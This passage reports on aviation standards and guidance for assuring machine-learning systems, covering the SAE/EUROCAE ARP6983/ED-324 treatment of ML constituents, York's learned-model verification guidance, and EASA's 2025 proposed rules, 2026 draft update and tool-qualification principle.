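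Other aviation bodies also focus on the model as a whole. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) on their planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324, defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need. The standard treats this constituent as "a single entity for assurance purposes". Outside aviation, the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* allows developers to provide evidence from tests or from static analysis of the model, provided the evidence covers all the defined operating scenarios.

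In November 2025, EASA proposed rules that would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a draft update of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a human present. According to Christensen and colleagues, the draft repeats almost word for word the objective of verifying a model against its requirements.

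EASA (2026) wrote in a conference paper that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it must be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check.
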